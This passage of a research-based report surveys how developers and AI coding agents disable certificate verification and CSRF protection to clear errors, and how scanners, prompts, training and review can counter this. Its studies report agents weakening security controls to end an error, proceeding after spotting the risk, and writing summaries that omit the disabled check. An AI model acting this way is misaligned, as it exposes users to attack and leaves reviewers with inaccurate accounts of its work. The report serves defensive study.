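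Each default takes about a line to undo, but developers undid the block on unencrypted connections more than fifty times as often as the rule about user-installed certificates, probably because the block gets in the way more often. It breaks an app for all its users if the app depends on an old server without encryption, while the certificate rule mainly affects people behind company proxies and developers inspecting their own traffic. A safe default can therefore stay in use even when one line turns it off, if it rarely blocks something developers want.

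*Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020) found 8,935 apps whose developers had unnecessarily allowed HTTP for a server that also offered HTTPS. Another 1,609 apps contained a configuration from the instructions for MoPub, an advertising library. It allowed HTTP everywhere except to `example.com`, a placeholder that the developers had never replaced. The paper also found popular libraries that required developers to weaken their apps' settings, and proposed confining the weaker settings to the library.

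The `debug-overrides` section of Android's network security configuration file, which is meant for test certificates, looks like the part of Android's design most useful against fixes that disable security checks. Its settings work only in debugging builds, which Google Play refuses to publish, so a developer can't ship test settings by accident, as Credit Karma did. Oltrogge and colleagues found the section in 10,085 apps. In 41 others, they found a traffic-inspection tool's certificate in the settings for the released app, though they counted only tools they could recognise by name.

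Google also announced in 2016 and 2017 that its store would reject apps with unsafe certificate code. Oltrogge and colleagues submitted vulnerable apps to test this, and the store blocked only trivial cases. They then scanned 15,000 recent apps and found vulnerable validation code in 5,511, although some of that code may never run. Google's measures may still explain part of the gap between Google Play and AppChina in the 2026 scan, though the stores differ in many other ways.

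### Warnings beside insecure answers

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, tried to intervene before developers copy insecure code. They trained a neural network to recognise insecure uses of Java's encryption functions and used it to change what visitors to Stack Overflow see. An insecure snippet gets a warning and a list of similar secure snippets, and a reminder appears if the visitor copies it anyway. Search results rank posts that contain only secure code higher.

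In a user study, participants wrote code for two cryptographic tasks that Android developers often get wrong. Those who used the modified site submitted significantly more secure solutions than the control group. Their code worked equally well, which is an advantage over restricting developers to official documentation.

Ordinary warnings on Stack Overflow had not kept insecure snippets out of apps. The new design combined warnings with recommendations of secure code to copy instead. This was possible because 99.37% of the insecure encryption examples had a secure alternative for the same purpose. The researchers did not compare alternative designs, so it isn't clear how much the warnings would achieve without the recommendations.

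A good alternative is harder to recommend for certificate errors than for insecure encryption code, because a secure encryption snippet usually works in any program, while the fix for `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` depends on which issuer is missing. A site would probably help more by showing the asker how to identify the missing issuer than by showing similar code.

### What scanners flag and miss

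Code scanners can flag a disabling fix after somebody has written it. CodeQL, the scanner that GitHub runs on projects that enable it, has a separate rule for each language and problem. The rules' help pages include *Disabled TLS certificate check* for Rust, *CSRF protection weakened or disabled*, which has a Python version and a Ruby version, and *Missing CSRF middleware* for JavaScript. GitHub rates each rule's precision, meaning how likely its alerts are to be real problems:

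| Language | What the rule looks for | Precision | In the default set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | `verify=False` in Requests | Medium | No |
| Rust | `danger_accept_invalid_certs` and its equivalent for server names | High | Yes |
| Java | `csrf.disable()` in Spring | High | Yes |
| Python | CSRF check missing from the application's settings | High | Yes |
| Ruby | Token verification skipped | High | Yes |
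| JavaScript | No CSRF check on a site that uses login cookies | High | Yes |

A project that uses CodeQL's default query set gets no alert for `verify=False`. To get one, its owner has to choose the extended set, which GitHub's *JavaScript and TypeScript queries for CodeQL analysis* describes as the alternative. CodeQL's rule ratings come without published error rates, and a highly rated rule can still flag harmless code.

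Exemptions for a single route are harder to detect. CodeQL's help page for Java describes only a match for `csrf.disable()`, so CodeQL would probably miss the exemption for `/account/address` in the online shop. GitHub's code library for Python rules distinguishes application-wide settings from those that apply to one part of the application. In the Python help page's example, which is application-wide, someone has commented out the CSRF line in a list of Django security components, probably while testing, according to GitHub.

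Semgrep's *no-csrf-exempt* rule flags every Django route with the `@csrf_exempt` decorator and recommends removing it. The rule would flag an exempted address form, but also an exempted route that only a payment company's server calls, because both have the same decorator.

Rules that look for dangerous code also miss checks that an agent has deleted and bypasses like IPC's login. The JavaScript rule suggests a partial solution because it looks for a missing protection instead of a setting that turns the protection off.

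Developers can also silence the scanner without fixing the problem, just as they can with the original check. Android Studio, Google's programming tool, recommends a backup key for apps that use pinning. Oltrogge and colleagues found that some developers had satisfied the tool by entering a run of identical letters or a copy of the first key with one character changed, neither of which added security. Lovable's scan could also be satisfied without making an app more secure.

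None of the help pages shows that switching a rule on leads to fewer disabled checks. A small test by Sajadi and colleagues comes closest, though it measured warnings in a model's answers. They took 50 questions containing vulnerable code about which none of their three models had warned, and sent them to GPT-4 again with additions:

| Addition to the question | Questions with a warning on Stack Overflow, of 25 | Other questions, of 25 |
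|---|---|---|
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 | 6 |
| The same phrase with CodeQL's description of the flaw | 24 | 20 |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide to new questions, because the researchers had rewritten those questions so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In that column, models given the short phrase failed to mention three quarters of the flaws, while models given the scanner's description mentioned most of them. But the test favours CodeQL, because the researchers had used it to identify flaws when they built the dataset. They also didn't resend the unchanged questions, some of which might have drawn a warning on a second attempt.

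In four of the 50 answers with scanner output, GPT-4 addressed the security flaw but ignored the user's question, leaving the original error unfixed.

### Prompts, instructions and stronger models

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether instructions reduce how often agents disable security controls to fix errors. They selected 70 vulnerabilities from their AI-built applications and restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same functionality and checked by hand whether the flaw came back.

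The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt of the kind a non-programmer might write. Seven variations each changed one thing, and the researchers ran every combination three times. Nine of the 70 flaws were function-fix side effects, the group in which an agent had weakened a control to end an error:

| What changed from the baseline | Function-fix flaws returned, of 27 runs | All flaws returned, of 210 runs |
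|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 (48%) | 54 (26%) |
| Added security-hardening instructions | 7 (26%) | 25 (12%) |
| Prompt said the code should be ready for production | 7 (26%) | 23 (11%) |
| Prompt asked for well-structured code | 9 (33%) | 48 (23%) |
| Prompt asked the agent to review its changes | 11 (41%) | 50 (24%) |
| Longer prompt with technical details | 15 (56%) | 96 (46%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 11 (41%) | 83 (40%) |
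| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 10 (37%) | 55 (26%) |

Across all eight versions, function-fix flaws came back in 83 of 216 runs (38%), more often than any other kind. The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already disabled a control once, so this is not the rate at which agents do so in general.

Telling the agent that the code was for production nearly halved the function-fix flaws, as did giving it security instructions. Both worked better on flaws where the agent had missed an unstated security rule, which fell from 16 of 66 runs to 4 with the production prompt and 6 with the instructions. This may be because a reminder helps an agent remember a rule but doesn't give it another way to get rid of the error.

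The function-fix results rest on only nine situations. If two of them had gone from always insecure to always secure, that alone would explain the fall from 13 to 7. Results also varied between identical runs, with the three attempts differing in 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup. The researchers counted only whether the flaw returned, so an agent that left the original error unrepaired would have scored as secure.

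The longer prompt made things worse. The researchers read the agents' records and concluded that the technical instructions led the agents to follow the request more literally and use their own judgement less. The stronger model did no better than the baseline overall, and even the weaker model did slightly better on function-fix flaws. These last differences could easily be due to chance at this sample size.

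In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent identified the risk but went ahead, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of a secure solution. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness block the agent from finishing a task until such a risk is resolved. They did not test this, but it is sensible because the agent has already identified the problem.

The security-hardening instructions are also the closest thing to a test of written project rules. Coding agents read files such as `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session, so a team could use one to forbid turning off certificate verification to clear an error. No published trial seems to have measured a rule that explicitly forbids such fixes. Agents do follow these files, even when the instructions are bad. In one of the audited applications, `CLAUDE.md` told the agent to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which only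 shifts each character by a fixed amount, and the agent did.

### Training on security tests

Training could change a model's behavior without needing instructions every time. Wang and colleagues built AuraForge to produce the security tests that such training needs. Like SusVibes, it removes a feature from a real project and has an agent write it again. A model then writes tests that attack the rewritten feature and check whether the attack succeeds. AuraForge keeps a set of tests only if the old vulnerable code fails them and the repaired code passes.

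Human-written tests for the same vulnerabilities wrongly rejected 16.7% of 635 secure solutions, compared with 2.8% for AuraForge's tests. Both sets caught just over 98% of insecure solutions. Most of the wrong rejections by human-written tests happened because the tests required a detail of the original repair. For example, a program can stop an unauthorised visitor by refusing the request or by redirecting to the login page, and a test that accepts only one of these will fail a correct program that does the other.

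For training, the researchers collected solutions by a stronger model, kept those that were both working and secure, and trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on them. The table gives its results on the 186 SusVibes tasks, converted from percentages, with the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no extra training | 24 | 4 | 17% |
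| Trained on solutions chosen with human-written tests | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Trained on solutions chosen with AuraForge's tests | 52 | 11 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 157 | 40 | 25% |

The trained models produced more secure solutions mainly because they produced more working ones. The secure share of working code rose only slightly, and by about the same amount with either set of tests. The researchers would have needed a third copy of the model, trained on working solutions whether or not they were secure, to find out what the security tests contributed. The improvement also might not carry over to avoiding fixes that disable security controls, because the tasks contain no security error to get past.

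### What a reviewer can do with such a change

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises reading every changed file rather than approving a pull request based on its description, because agents often edit things that nobody asked them to change. For example, an agent's pull request called "Fix order sync" might change 14 files, one of which now calls the supplier with `verify=False`. Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, but each step addresses a cause or a failure that the studies found.

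1. Name the control and what it protects. Here it is certificate verification, and it protects the secret key that the script sends. For a CSRF exemption, SonarSource suggests asking whether the application logs users in with cookies and whether a request can change data. If either answer is yes, there is a risk.
2. Find out what was refused. Take the line out, run the program where it failed, and read the error. If nothing fails any more, leave the line out. When an agent made the change, look in the record of its session, since its closing summary may omit both the error and the switch.
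3. Repair the cause. If that has to wait, make the exemption as narrow as possible: one connection instead of the whole program, or one route instead of the whole application. An exemption that only development needs belongs in a setting that released versions ignore, like Android's `debug-overrides`. Give it a named owner, who will remove it.
4. Add a negative test, so that the same fix can't quietly return.

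For the order script, the negative test can use a local server that returns ordinary orders but has a self-signed certificate:

```python
def test_refuses_untrusted_server(untrusted_server):
    with pytest.raises(requests.exceptions.SSLError):
        fetch_orders(untrusted_server.url)
```

This test checks what an attacker could achieve, so it still passes if somebody later changes how the script finds its list of issuers. Adding a second server, whose certificate comes from a trusted issuer but has the wrong name, would catch code that checks only the signature. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, human-written tests missed 30 insecure solutions, 23 of them because the tests tried only one input or one route into the code.

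OWASP recommends that the agent that wrote the code not be the only author of its security tests, and that the project automatically flag any pull request that deletes or weakens a test. A test that connects `fetch_orders` to a false server will fail if `verify=False` is reintroduced, because the function will return that server's orders instead of raising an error.
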